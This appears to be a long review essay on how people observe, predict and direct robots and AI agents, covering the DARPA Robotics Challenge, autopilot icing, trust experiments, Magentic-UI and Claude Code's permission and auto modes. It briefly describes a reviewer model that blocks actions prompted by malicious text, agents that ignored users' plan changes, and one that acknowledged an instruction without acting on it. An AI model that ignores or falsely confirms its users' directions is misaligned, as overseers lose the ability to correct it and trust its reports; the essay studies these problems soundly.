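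Driving was nearly the reverse. The team had developed software that could steer the car by itself but ran out of time to finish it, so the operator steered with the arrow keys on a keyboard. This ordinary remote control was good enough for full marks in the last two driving runs. Most of the lost points came from the first two, in which the robot had trouble getting into the car and ready to drive. In one of them, its arm got stuck in the back.

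Training is another possible explanation. Anyone on the team could try out as an operator, but had to complete a task many times and show a high probability of scoring full marks. Operators had to retake the test after every software change. The engineers built practice courses with steeper hills and thicker mud than DARPA's examples. Nobody operated the robot in more than one of the three tasks. The 2017 account describes the contest as partly a sporting event and calls hours of practice pivotal to the hose result.

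No other team used the same robot software and operators with a conventional interface, so the ranking cannot separate the effect of the design method from that of other factors such as the software and the operators. It does show that a team could win clearly while keeping a person closely involved in the robot's work, even over a slow connection and under a rule meant to favour autonomy.

### From simulation to a real robot

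In December 2013 the contest moved from simulation to real robots, in a round called the Trials, and the team came second. Its walking controls carried over unchanged, but its arm controls did not, because the real robot's sensors measured joint angles inaccurately and the virtual arm no longer matched the real one. The interface had given the operator enough information in simulation but not with these noisier sensors, so the team began showing where the laser scanner detected the arm as well as where the joint sensors placed it.

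The robot fell during the valve task because its faulty right knee gave way. The team knew about the fault and knew that squatting strained the knees, but forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked.

At the 2015 finals in Pomona, California, each robot had one hour to complete eight tasks in a single run: drive, get out of the car, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, plug in a cord, cross rubble and climb stairs. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*, only three of the 23 teams completed all eight. Johnson's team was one of them. It scored seven points on the first day despite two falls. On the second day it worked more slowly and completed every task in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, which earned it second place and a million dollars.

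Atlas first fell on a step down between concrete blocks. It could not bend its ankles far enough for such steps unless the operator changed some walking settings beforehand. The operator could have done so, but the team didn't realise this step required it. Directability did not help without some warning of what the robot was about to do. The second fall, on the stairs, had several causes, including a programming error and the rush to finish in time.

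By then the team had applied the same ideas to its own people. One operator gave the robot its commands. A co-pilot sat beside the operator with a checklist based on mistakes made in practice, called out reminders and stepped in when the operator was about to make an error. Two others planned the order of the run. The team collected data on the co-pilot's interventions and concluded that this arrangement can prevent many failures, but its 2017 account does not include the figures.

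Other teams also did well by combining a person's abilities with a robot's. The Robot Report described the Florida team's method as a "sliding scale of autonomy" on which the operator took over when the robot got stuck, and said that the third-placed team, from Carnegie Mellon, worked similarly. But Johnson and colleagues had spent years arguing against putting autonomy on a single scale. In their interface, the operator could help with one part of an action while the robot carried on with the rest.

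A joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon was perhaps more reliable than Johnson's team. It scored 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days and was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a physical rescue, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Johnson's team scored 15, with two falls. A one-point difference is little evidence of whose design method was better.

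Most of what is known about why teams succeeded comes from the teams themselves. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson and colleagues asked teams to volunteer accounts of how much autonomy they had used and why errors occurred, and also reviewed the videos. More independently, researchers who observed teams at both the Trials and the finals found that success depended on high levels of technique and training, simulating actions before carrying them out, and combining data from different sensors (summarised in Boston Engineering, 2022). Simulating an action helps an operator anticipate it, and combining sensor data helps the operator see what is going on, so these findings offer some outside support for predictability and observability. The importance of training also strengthens the suspicion that practice explains a good part of the Florida team's success.

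In *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the contest schedule limited how much they could experiment. They present the method mainly as a way to connect theory to what engineers build and measure, which helped a team with limited resources concentrate on the most critical problems.

### More autonomy, with the operator still able to step in

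After the finals the team concluded that humanoid robots were not yet ready for disasters. The robots lacked balance, autonomy and the ability to detect their own problems, and good cooperation with the operator had made up for these weaknesses in the contest. The engineers therefore set out to have the robot do more by itself. They combined simple actions, such as walking to a place or grasping an object, into longer behaviours. In one demonstration Atlas found balls on the floor and picked them up without help.

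Every behaviour had what the team called a coactive layer, which showed the operator what the robot was doing and would do next, and let the operator change it. An operator who noticed a misplaced footstep could pause the robot, move the footstep and resume the behaviour from the same point. According to IHMC, this "greatly increases the operator's trust and confidence in the system" and makes operation faster and more reliable.

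That sentence comes close to the claim that directability raises trust, and it comes from people with years of experience operating robots. But the team reports no measurement of trust and no comparison between operators who could intervene and those who could not. Even if trust did rise, the layer made the robot easier to observe, predict and direct, so any of the three changes could have caused it. The operators in the contests had also helped build the system or trained on it intensively, and they may have trusted it for that reason.

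Duncan Calvert, the engineer who served as co-pilot in 2015, continued this work in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*. The system's architecture is based on coactive design, affordance templates and behaviour trees. An affordance template is a virtual model of an object that carries instructions for using it, much like the virtual hose of 2013. A behaviour tree is a branching plan of actions and conditions. The paper lists 20 desirable qualities for such a system, including observability, predictability, directability, speed, reliability and ease of testing.

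The system's history partly resembles the scripting episode. Calvert describes hard-coded behaviours from 2016 to 2019, then sequences in 2022 and 2023 that an operator could edit while the system was running. Later versions let operators preview actions, reorder them and see them on a timeline. They also include conditions and fallbacks, so a behaviour can switch to an alternative when a step fails. In 2013, the operator had to handle that kind of recovery.

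The institute's robots have used the system mostly to get through doors, which requires walking and handling at the same time. In July 2024, a robot called Nadia went through three doors in a row. Between 20 and 24 January 2026, the team developed the first door-pulling behaviour for a newer robot, Alex. It wrote a door-pushing behaviour from scratch on 22 February and adapted its work to a break room door on 26 March. Alex has also sorted coloured balls between two tables.

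Calvert's three hypotheses, none of which concerns trust, are about how fast the robot can work, how fast people can write new behaviours for it, and how fast they can adapt or combine existing ones.

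## What observability and predictability do

The Florida team's operators had a great deal of information on their screens, but observability also requires a person to notice the information, work out what it means, and be able to act on it. If any of these steps fails, the information may be of no use.

For Johnson and Vera, observability concerns the past and present state of a partner and the work, while predictability concerns what comes next. The two are closely connected because the way something has been changing is often the best clue to where it is heading. Pilots can lack both when an autopilot is flying through ice.

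### The autopilot and the ice

An autopilot can hide the effects of ice from the pilots. As ice adds drag and reduces lift, the autopilot raises the nose to hold altitude. If one wing carries more ice than the other, it keeps the wings level by moving the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft. When the autopilot reaches its limit, it disconnects, and the pilots suddenly have to control an aircraft that may already be rolling or about to stall.

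A former pilot of the ATR-42, a twin-engined turboprop, describes such an event in NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing*. The aircraft had been in icing conditions for about 12 minutes, with the autopilot on, when the captain reduced power to slow down before lowering the landing gear. At 157 knots the aircraft stalled and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled 80 degrees to the left and then 60 degrees to the right, and lost 600 feet before the crew recovered. There was no stall warning before the aircraft began to shake. In a worse case in January 2006, the autopilot of a Saab 340 shut off in icing as the aircraft climbed out of San Luis Obispo, California. According to AIN's *Icing- and Autopilot-related Incidents* (2009), the pilots nearly lost control and the aircraft fell 5,000 feet during the recovery.

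The information pilots need often exists somewhere in the aircraft. The data recorder on the ATR 72 that crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 logged 96 measurements, including aileron position. Investigators relied on them to find the cause, but the crew did not have that analysis in time to use it.

People can miss even a visible signal. On some aircraft the control column moves with the autopilot's corrections, so a pilot watching it closely could see the corrections growing. But when the column moves only slightly over several minutes, the pilot can easily miss it, especially during a busy approach. Jalaeian and colleagues warn designers not to assume that people will notice or understand a signal just because it is there.

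Pilots can also notice a reading and misunderstand it. The US National Transportation Safety Board warns in *Flying in Icing Conditions?* that a quarter of an inch of ice on the front edge of a wing can raise the stall speed by 25 to 40 knots. A pilot who reads the airspeed correctly may therefore be much closer to a stall than they realize. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing data in context to prevent similar misunderstandings. Their example is a marathon runner in hospital whose naturally low heart rate keeps setting off an alarm meant for other patients. Misjudging the margin above a stall is more dangerous than this false alarm, because it can make a pilot think the plane is safe.

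Finally, pilots may recognize the ice and still delay removing it. According to the same NTSB alert, some pilots had learned to wait until the ice reached a certain thickness before inflating the rubber boots that break it off the wing. They feared that inflating the boots too early would leave a bridge of ice that the boots could no longer reach.

Several signals could make the autopilot's sudden handover less of a surprise:

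- how much correction the autopilot is applying, compared with the normal amount
- whether that correction is growing, and how fast
- how much more it can apply before it disconnects
- the speed at which the wing would stall in its present, icy condition
- a warning, well before the limit, that the pilots may soon have to take over, with the likely reason

After the Saab incident, the NTSB recommended the simpler remedy of having turboprop operators teach their pilots to switch off the autopilot in icing and fly by hand, except during intermittent periods of high workload. A pilot flying by hand feels the aircraft becoming harder to hold. This restores observability by giving up the automation, and the exception shows the drawback, since pilots most want an autopilot when they are busy. A display of the autopilot's effort might let them keep its help without losing track of what it is doing.

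### Ways to be predictable

The simplest way for a machine to be predictable is to behave regularly. If a robot always crosses a river by the same bridge, people can predict its route without further explanation. The drawback is that the robot will still go to the bridge when the riverbed is dry and a shorter route is open. A machine that adapts to new conditions behaves less regularly, so it has to make itself predictable in some other way, such as announcing what it is about to do.

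Agreed conventions let partners anticipate each other without constant announcements, and many of these conventions are tacit. A driver who agrees to lead a convoy doesn't usually say she'll wait if a red light stops the car behind her, but the driver of that car counts on it.

A partner can use progress reports to check whether work is still going as expected. Johnson and Vera's example is the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The original model bounced around a room at random. A later model built a map and planned its route, which made it more efficient and let its app show the owner how long the cleaning would take. It would have been hard to add a time estimate to the original without changing how it moved, so making a machine predictable can require changes to its algorithms as well as its display.

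In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable robot motion from legible robot motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer can quickly infer the goal from the motion.

When a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, someone who already knows the target will expect the hand to go straight there. But for most of the way, a straight reach looks much the same for either cup. A reach that swings out to one side reveals the target sooner, though it looks odd to someone who already knew it. The best movement therefore depends on what the partner knows. An operator who has just marked a hose for the robot needs the predictable, straight reach, while a passer-by who has to keep out of the robot's way may need the more legible, curved one.

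Johnson and colleagues mention this distinction in their 2014 account of coactive design but, for simplicity, use "predictability" for both. This shortens the list of requirements, but a designer who follows it could satisfy one kind of observer and confuse the other.

### What happened when an agent became more autonomous

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when a software agent does more by itself but communicates no more than before. They used a simple computer game called Blocks World for Teams, in which a person and an agent each moved a figure through nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to deliver to a drop zone in a set order. The two could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in.

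The participants were 24 students at Delft University of Technology. They trained until they were proficient, then played once with each of four versions of the agent.

| Version | What the person ordered | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
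| 3 | Finding or delivering a colour | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | Achieving the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch next |

Johnson and colleagues programmed the agent never to make a mistake, so that misplaced trust in a faulty agent could not explain the results. It followed the strategy most human players used, which the researchers expected people to find easy to understand. But it reported only that it had completed a task, and never what it had seen or what it planned to do.

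Participants ranked the four versions by how demanding each was to work with and by how aware they had been of what the agent was doing and would do next. As autonomy rose, the burden of managing the agent fell, and so did awareness. Both trends were strong, with test statistics of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness. The threshold for significance was 7.8.

The effect on performance was less clear. Johnson and colleagues had predicted that performance would improve with autonomy up to a point and then get worse. Average completion times followed that pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical coordination error, such as fetching a block the other player already had, added only about 30 seconds.

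Johnson and colleagues also point out that 83% of participants were not at their fastest with the fully autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the four versions did not really differ, about 75% of participants would be fastest with one of the other three by chance.

The errors better support the idea that opacity hurts teamwork. The person and the agent held blocks of the same colour almost exclusively with version 4, where the agent chose its own blocks. The fully autonomous agent also kept the person from entering a room far more often than the others did. Players lost ten blocks by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order, five of them with version 4 and three with version 1, but the total is too small for a reliable comparison.

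Participants preferred version 3, and 63% thought it made the best-performing team, compared with 17% for version 4. Their reasons included being able to anticipate the agent, and one participant liked that it was "automatic, but still have control".

That comment also points to the experiment's main weakness, which is that as the agent became more autonomous, the person both saw less of its work and had fewer ways to direct it. The only order the person could give version 4 was to achieve the goal. Johnson and colleagues concentrated on opacity but acknowledge that autonomy also affects predictability and directability. To separate these effects, they would have needed a fully autonomous agent that reported what it was doing, and another that the person could redirect. The experiment also didn't measure trust, only burden, awareness and preference.

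### Explanations and trust

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, measured trust more directly, in an experiment where a robot departed from an agreed plan. They analysed data from 82 participants in a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. The team had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter to deliver supplies. The robot chose the route, while the participant stayed close to it and counted red and blue barrels that might be bombs.

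Participants first saw a video of the planned route, which crossed a river by a bridge, and then followed the robot along it in a training mission. In the real mission the river had dried up, and the robot turned off the route before the participant could see the river. It did so silently for half the participants, while for the others it gave spoken updates throughout and announced at the turn that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up.

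The participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale four times during the mission. The ratings fell after the unexplained turn. In the group that received an explanation, they stayed stable and were 1.2 points higher than in the silent group. The gap later narrowed to 0.8 points.

The spoken updates made no difference to trust in the training mission, when the robot did what everyone had seen in the video. Kox and colleagues conclude that the video had already set expectations, so the updates added little until the robot did something unexpected. This suggests to designers that a machine's explanations matter most as it departs from the plan.

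The speech could have affected the ratings, since only one group heard the robot talk. The groups did not differ in training, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 24, and they were playing a game with no real risk of running out of supplies.

Kox and colleagues also varied how the mission ended. Half the teams arrived two minutes early. The others missed the helicopter because the riverbed had not dried fully and had turned to quicksand. By the end, the robot's ratings were 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, twice the remaining gap between the explained and unexplained turns. Participants who had heard the explanation lost about as much trust after failure as those who had not, although Kox and colleagues had expected the explanation to soften the effect.

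The robot gave the same reason in every explained mission, and in the half that failed, the reason turned out to be wrong in a way that mattered. Until people saw the outcome, their trust held up about equally well whether the mission went on to succeed or fail. The explanation prevented a loss of trust, but it didn't help people tell a good decision from a bad one. For that, they would have needed something they could check, such as a picture of the riverbed or an estimate of how sure the robot was.

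The ratings also measured how trustworthy the robot seemed, not whether people would rely on it. Participants had to follow the robot whatever they thought of it, so the experiment could not show whether the silent turn would have made them take over or go their own way.

### Showing people what an agent believes about them

Seeing a partner's beliefs can be as important as seeing its actions. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) studied an online game in which a person walked to one of several numbered stations, and a software agent had to work out which one and bring the right tool. The pair did better the fewer steps they needed, so the person had to move legibly, in Dragan and colleagues' sense, while keeping the route short.

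The fetcher worked by elimination. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to one. It committed to a station once its probability passed 95%. With four equally likely stations, a step away from three of them would raise the fourth from 25% to about 87%. A second such step would raise it above 99%, and the fetcher would set off.

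Amitai and colleagues analysed data from 279 participants in three groups. One group always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and the third could not see it. The information did not significantly change the number of steps (p = 0.965), the time taken (p = 0.928), satisfaction (p = 0.11) or workload (p = 0.235).

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that sharing beliefs boosts the perception of collaboration, rests on written comments rather than the satisfaction scale. Of the participants who could not see the fetcher's beliefs, 36% described confusion or apparently random behaviour, while 49% of those who could always see them described deliberately trying to influence the fetcher, for example by coaxing it towards a particular toolbox. The researchers used ChatGPT to find these themes, which the first author then checked.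 The researchers also write that sharing goals fosters trust, but none of the scales they report measured trust in the fetcher.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have briefly overloaded people at moments that an average workload score would miss. Another possible explanation is that the display gave people no new way to act. Everyone could already steer the fetcher by choosing where to walk, and could watch how it responded. Seeing its beliefs made steering it easier to understand, but perhaps not much more effective.

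Amitai and colleagues cite other research that found the same pattern. In work by Claudia Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, robots that shared their intentions gained trust and seemed better to collaborate with, but did not significantly improve performance. In a study by Marin Le Guillou and colleagues, agents that communicated their intentions also gained trust without better results.

### Too much information, and too much trust

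The main objection to making machines more observable is that people have limited attention. If a person had to follow everything a robot does, delegating work to it would save no effort. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that an operator who faces dozens of alarms may miss the important one. They suggest giving critical signals a distinctive look or sound, and dividing signals between sight and hearing so that one does not mask another.

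Neither Kox nor Amitai found that information raised workload. In Kox's study, participants also counted barrels about as accurately whether or not the robot spoke. But the robot made only four short announcements per mission, and the fetcher's display covered only a handful of stations. These results show that people can follow a small amount of relevant information with little extra effort, but they are weak evidence about a control room or an aircraft cockpit. Kox and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that transparency raises workload, while others found that it lowers it or has no effect.

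One response is for the machine to report only departures from the plan, which is consistent with Kox's finding that routine updates made no difference. But like Fong's yes-or-no dialogue, this does not protect against mistakes the machine makes confidently. Johnson and Vera call a machine's hidden limits "invisible incompetence", and give the example of image-recognition software that a tiny change to its data can fool. A person who sees only the software's confident answers cannot calibrate their trust in it. They need information that does not depend on the machine's judgement, such as the raw camera picture.

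Information can also produce unwarranted trust in the machine. Kox's robot kept people's trust by giving a reason that was sometimes bad, and a language model's fluent account of its plan may have a similar effect. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) warns that people easily misplace their trust in an agent whose plan merely seems plausible. If the aim is calibration, a display should raise trust when the machine is right and lower it when the machine is wrong. An experiment that reports only average trust cannot show whether a display does this.

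### Seeing a failure coming without being able to stop it

Even accurate and timely information has limited value if the partner cannot act on it. In a 2007 field study by Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen, which Johnson and colleagues discuss in their 2014 paper, scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. They could not watch it carry out their commands, which made problems hard to interpret. They were also sometimes unsure why it had made a decision. Better observability and predictability would have helped with both. But the scientists had no authority over some of the robot's actions, so they could not have changed a bad decision about those actions even if they had seen it clearly.

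Similarly, Kox's participants noticed that the robot had left the route, and half of them heard why, but the robot could not wait for them and they had to stay close to it. Kox and colleagues propose that a robot ask permission before departing from a plan, or that the partners agree beforehand on when it may. With the Florida team's second grasping script, the operator could also foresee a bad step but could only respond by abandoning the sequence.

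Having a way to intervene is not always enough either. AAIB (2017), a bulletin from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes an ATR 72 whose crew realised it could not climb to its planned 17,000 feet. They asked to level off at 13,000 feet to pick up speed, and air traffic control agreed. As the aircraft levelled off and began a turn of about 10 degrees, it went out of control for a time. The autopilot had been on until then. The crew had noticed a problem and chosen a response, but this happened before the aircraft could regain its speed.

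How early a warning comes matters as much as how clear it is. A pilot who learns several minutes ahead that the autopilot is nearing the limit of what it can correct can switch on the de-icing boots, gain speed or leave the icy air. With two seconds' notice, the pilot can do little more than grab the controls.

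## How a machine takes direction

To direct a machine, a person forms an instruction and sends it through an interface. The machine interprets the instruction, and its planner works out how to act on it. The machine then complies or objects, and confirms what it has done. If any of these steps fails, the instruction may have no effect or the wrong effect.

According to Johnson and Bradshaw, directability requires a usable channel for the person's instructions and a "disposition for compliance" in the machine, so that the instructions affect its behaviour. A stop button that the software doesn't reliably check fails to meet this definition.

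### Where an instruction can fail

To give an instruction, a person has to know that something needs changing and what to ask for. The Florida team's operator could have prepared Atlas for the step that made it fall in 2015, but did not know the robot needed preparing.

An interface can register a direction the user did not intend. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, pressing Shift+Tab normally switches between working modes, but when the agent has just presented a plan, pressing those keys approves the plan. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to leave planning at that point has to press Escape first. A user who forgets may approve a plan they meant to drop.

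A machine can misinterpret an instruction even when the words are clear. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype for directing agents that browse the web and write code. One user asked for weekend prices, and the agent chose Monday's.

A machine may also understand an instruction that its planner can't use. Johnson and Bradshaw's example is a route planner. Suppose it accepts only a start and a destination. A driver who knows a bridge is closed can't pass this on, and adding a microphone wouldn't help, because the planner can't represent a road to avoid.

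It is harder to tell from outside why an agent did not comply. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study were disappointed that the agents did not take up their changes to the plan, and one said the system seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". An agent like this may have misread the change, failed to fit it into the plan or carried on as before, but the user sees only that the change had no effect.

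A confirmation can mislead the user when an agent acknowledges an instruction without acting on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university. Partway through, the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a landmark in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged this but left the old starting point in the map's "From" box, so its answer was for the wrong trip. A useful confirmation would have included the route's current starting point instead of only acknowledging the message.

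### Commands, hints and what lies between

Directability in the 2014 sense covers much more than commands. Its forms differ in how strictly they bind the machine and how soon they take effect. Suppose a supervisor is directing a robot truck on its way to survey a bridge after a hurricane.

| Form | Example | How far it binds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn back" | The truck should do it or explain why not | At once, or as soon as it is safe |
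| Standing policy | "Ask before you abandon a survey" | Covers every such decision until someone lifts it | Whenever the situation arises |
| Goal change | "Survey the hospital instead" | Fixes the result but leaves the method open | Once the truck has a new plan |
| Suggestion | "The coast road may be quicker" | The truck may decline | When it next chooses a route |
| Warning | "The bridge may be unsafe" | The truck should take the danger into account, but can choose how | Before it reaches the danger, if the warning is to help |
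| Information | "The river has risen a metre" | Requires no particular response | When the truck next uses the fact |

Looser forms of direction often require a more capable machine. The truck can obey "turn back" if it is able to turn round, but if it is told that the river has risen, it has to work out that the low road may be flooded and then change its route. If it can't draw that conclusion, the supervisor has given it information but hasn't directed it. However, the supervisor only needs to know about the river, not which road is best.

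Instructions also vary in detail, from setting a single joint of a robot's arm to starting a script for an entire grasp. Detailed instructions leave less room for misinterpretation, but they take more of the operator's time and often need a fast connection. The Florida team rarely used its joint controls but sometimes found them essential, which is a good reason to offer more than one level of detail.

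A machine may not be able to obey even an urgent command immediately. A truck can safely stop at once on an empty road but not on a railway crossing. A machine that accepts interruptions therefore needs some way to finish or undo what it is doing before it obeys.

### Giving orders in advance

One person supervising many machines can't command each of them at every moment. In *Directing Agent Communities* (2001), Karen Myers and David Morley of the research institute SRI International proposed that the supervisor set policies instead. They built a prototype called TIGER, in which software agents controlled simulated trucks and helicopters gathering information after a hurricane in Central America. The agents could do their jobs without help and were free to act unless a policy limited them.

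Some policies require permission, for example before an agent abandons a survey with a priority above 3. Others require consultation, meaning the supervisor makes a decision, such as where to put a staging base. A strategy preference lets the agent decide but narrows its options. For example, the supervisor might tell agents to contact aid organisations for information before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast, or to keep two helicopters in reserve for evacuations.

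Myers and Morley also wanted policies for the whole group, such as keeping two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters. The 2001 prototype did not yet support these policies, which would require the trucks to coordinate. The supervisor could change policies during the work and also ask for more or less frequent reports.

A policy applies to situations its author hasn't seen, which makes it efficient but can also produce results the author didn't intend. *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002) gives an example in which the supervisor has told agents to take on any medical emergency involving more than five people. Such an emergency then occurs while every vehicle is busy. The software first discards the plans it can't carry out, including every plan for taking on the emergency, because those plans need a free vehicle. The only plan left is to ignore the emergency, which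 the policy forbids. The agent now has no permitted response, although the supervisor plainly wanted it to free a vehicle.

Strategy preferences can also contradict each other, as when one requires a plan that another rules out. Permission and consultation requirements don't have this problem, since two reasons to ask the supervisor are compatible. Myers and Morley's software resolves conflicts by dropping a policy or by changing what the agents are already doing to open up a better option. This keeps the agents working, but if the supervisor doesn't learn that the software has dropped a policy, they will go on believing it is in force.

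Programming agents now use similar rules. Claude Code lets users and organisations deny certain actions, allow them, or make the agent ask first. Deny rules apply even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks. Users can also write small programs that approve or block actions, but Anthropic says their approval does not override deny or ask rules. The stricter instruction takes precedence, which settles most contradictions, but an overly broad deny rule could still prevent the agent from finishing its job.

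### Directing agents built on language models

A complaint about learned systems in 2021 was that users had no way to give them direction. Someone who disagreed with an image classifier could reject its answer but could not tell it what it had overlooked. Agents built on large language models have largely solved this problem because they accept instructions in ordinary language at any point in a task. The remaining difficulties are mostly in what the agent does with an instruction.

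Magentic-UI lets the user direct a task before and during the work. Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work. The employee types the request, and the lead agent, the Orchestrator, asks a question if anything is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language and assigns each step to an agent, such as one that controls a web browser. The employee can edit the steps, ask for changes or request a new plan, for example to correct the booking link and the pick-up point. The agents don't start until the employee accepts the plan.

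Writing the plan in plain language is a compromise, because the user has to be able to edit it and the agents have to be able to carry out the edited version. A computer program could be more flexible, but many users would struggle to understand it.

Once work begins, the employee can follow the agents' progress and watch the browser. The employee can also pause the agents, send a correction, or take over the browser to choose a different seat and then hand it back. If the Orchestrator decides that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks for approval again.

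The system also asks the user to approve individual actions that may be irreversible. The developers sorted actions in advance, so scrolling down a page never needs approval and uploading a file always does. The effect of clicking a button depends on the button, so a language model determines whether each click needs approval.

Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people using Magentic-UI for an hour. After a demonstration, the participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their own preferences. They had mixed success changing it later.

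Four participants wanted to go back to a completed step, correct it and run the task again from there. Four also wanted an option besides yes and no when the system asked for approval. All the participants were new to Magentic-UI, so inexperience may explain some of their difficulties, but a yes-or-no question limits an expert just as much.

Claude Code has many of the same controls. In plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes but normally can't edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor or send it back with comments. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar approval step for another programming agent, which can also start planning on its own when a task looks ambiguous.

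When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose how closely to direct the next stage. They can review each edit or switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in their place. This model blocks actions that go beyond the request or appear to result from malicious text the agent has read. By November 2026, interactive sessions usually started in auto mode. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Users can still set rules and, according to Anthropic's documentation, interrupt the agent at any point to change its course.

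Zou and colleagues tested how well agents respond to such interruptions. They took 165 web tasks, such as planning a route or managing an online shop, and rewrote each request so that part of it arrived late. The agent started with a request that was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive. The user's follow-up message came once the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it had in an uninterrupted run.

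When the message added a requirement, the best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. Mistral Large 3, the weakest, completed about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. When the message corrected a mistake, Opus succeeded more than half the time, while agents that never received the correction nearly always failed. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

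The comparison shows that the agents used the corrections, but not how much getting them late hurt their performance. The agents might have failed some of the tasks even with the full request from the start. Measuring the effect of the delay would require also running the agents on each task with the full request from the start.

In another test, the user interrupted the agent up to three times, each time with information it needed. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three, a difference of one task out of 165. Zou and colleagues suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, which may be true, but such a small drop is weak evidence for it.

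### When the machine objects

In coactive design, people and machines are meant to direct each other. When Magentic-UI's agents get stuck, for example on a CAPTCHA, they can ask the user to step in. TIGER's agents could also decline a new task if their current one had a higher priority. Myers and Morley attribute such refusals to the agent and the supervisor having different information, rather than different goals.

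A machine that knows more than the person directing it may serve that person better by refusing an order. Gordon Briggs and Christina Wasylyshyn of the US Naval Research Laboratory call this constructive disobedience, in which an agent departs from an order to follow a higher rule or serve the order's purpose. They are most interested in cases where the agent believes the person would not have given the order if they had the agent's information.

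Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, tested how a robot's refusal of an unsafe order affects trust. They recruited 60 volunteers from two US naval centres and analysed responses from the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks. All participants read about the same two warehouse robots, which both first carried out a harmless order to move a pallet. A remote worker then told each robot to put a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot said "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other refused and explained that blocking it would violate safety regulations.

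Participants then rated both robots on three trust questionnaires and a single question about trustworthiness.

| Measure | Scale | Obedient robot | Refusing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to rely on the robot | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| Trust in its performance | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Moral trust | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| How often trust-related descriptions fit it | 11 steps | 8.63 | 9.63 |
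| Trustworthiness | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Participants also rated the refusing robot as less predictable, but only by 0.76 points on an 11-step scale. Individual answers varied so much (a standard deviation of 3.94) that this difference could be chance, although Briggs and Wasylyshyn found a similar one in an earlier study. Participants were equally keen for a good way to monitor either robot, so the refusal did not make them feel they could stop watching.

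The scenario made refusal look unusually good. The refusing robot was right and the obedient one created an obvious hazard, so the ratings reflect the robots' safety as much as their obedience. The refusing robot's explanation may also account for some of the trust, since its largest gain on the questionnaire about trust-related descriptions was for providing appropriate information and feedback. A robot that warned the worker and waited for an answer might have done equally well, but the experiment did not include one. Participants were also judging a robot's response to somebody else's order, and the refusal did not delay their own work.

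Briggs and Wasylyshyn didn't test robots that refuse without good reason or overlook a hazard. They suspect such errors could make people trust a refusing robot less than one that always obeys.

A refusal can be a form of direction, because the person may learn something from it. But the person has to be able to respond. If the warehouse has permanently closed that exit and the robot's map is out of date, the worker needs a way to correct the map or overrule the robot. Otherwise, the worker can't direct the robot in a case where the worker knows better.

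### What directing costs

Approval requests can take up people's attention with decisions they don't consider important. Half of the participants in the Magentic-UI study saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had just asked for the change. One said that watching the system all the time "defeats the whole purpose". But two participants preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary.

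Directing an AI tool can sometimes save attention. Koon (2025) argues in *A Beautiful Mind* that people who control where the tool contributes to their reasoning can keep it to the point they are considering and avoid reading extra material. Koon offers this as a design principle and does not test it, but it fits the common experience of asking a narrow question and receiving a long report.

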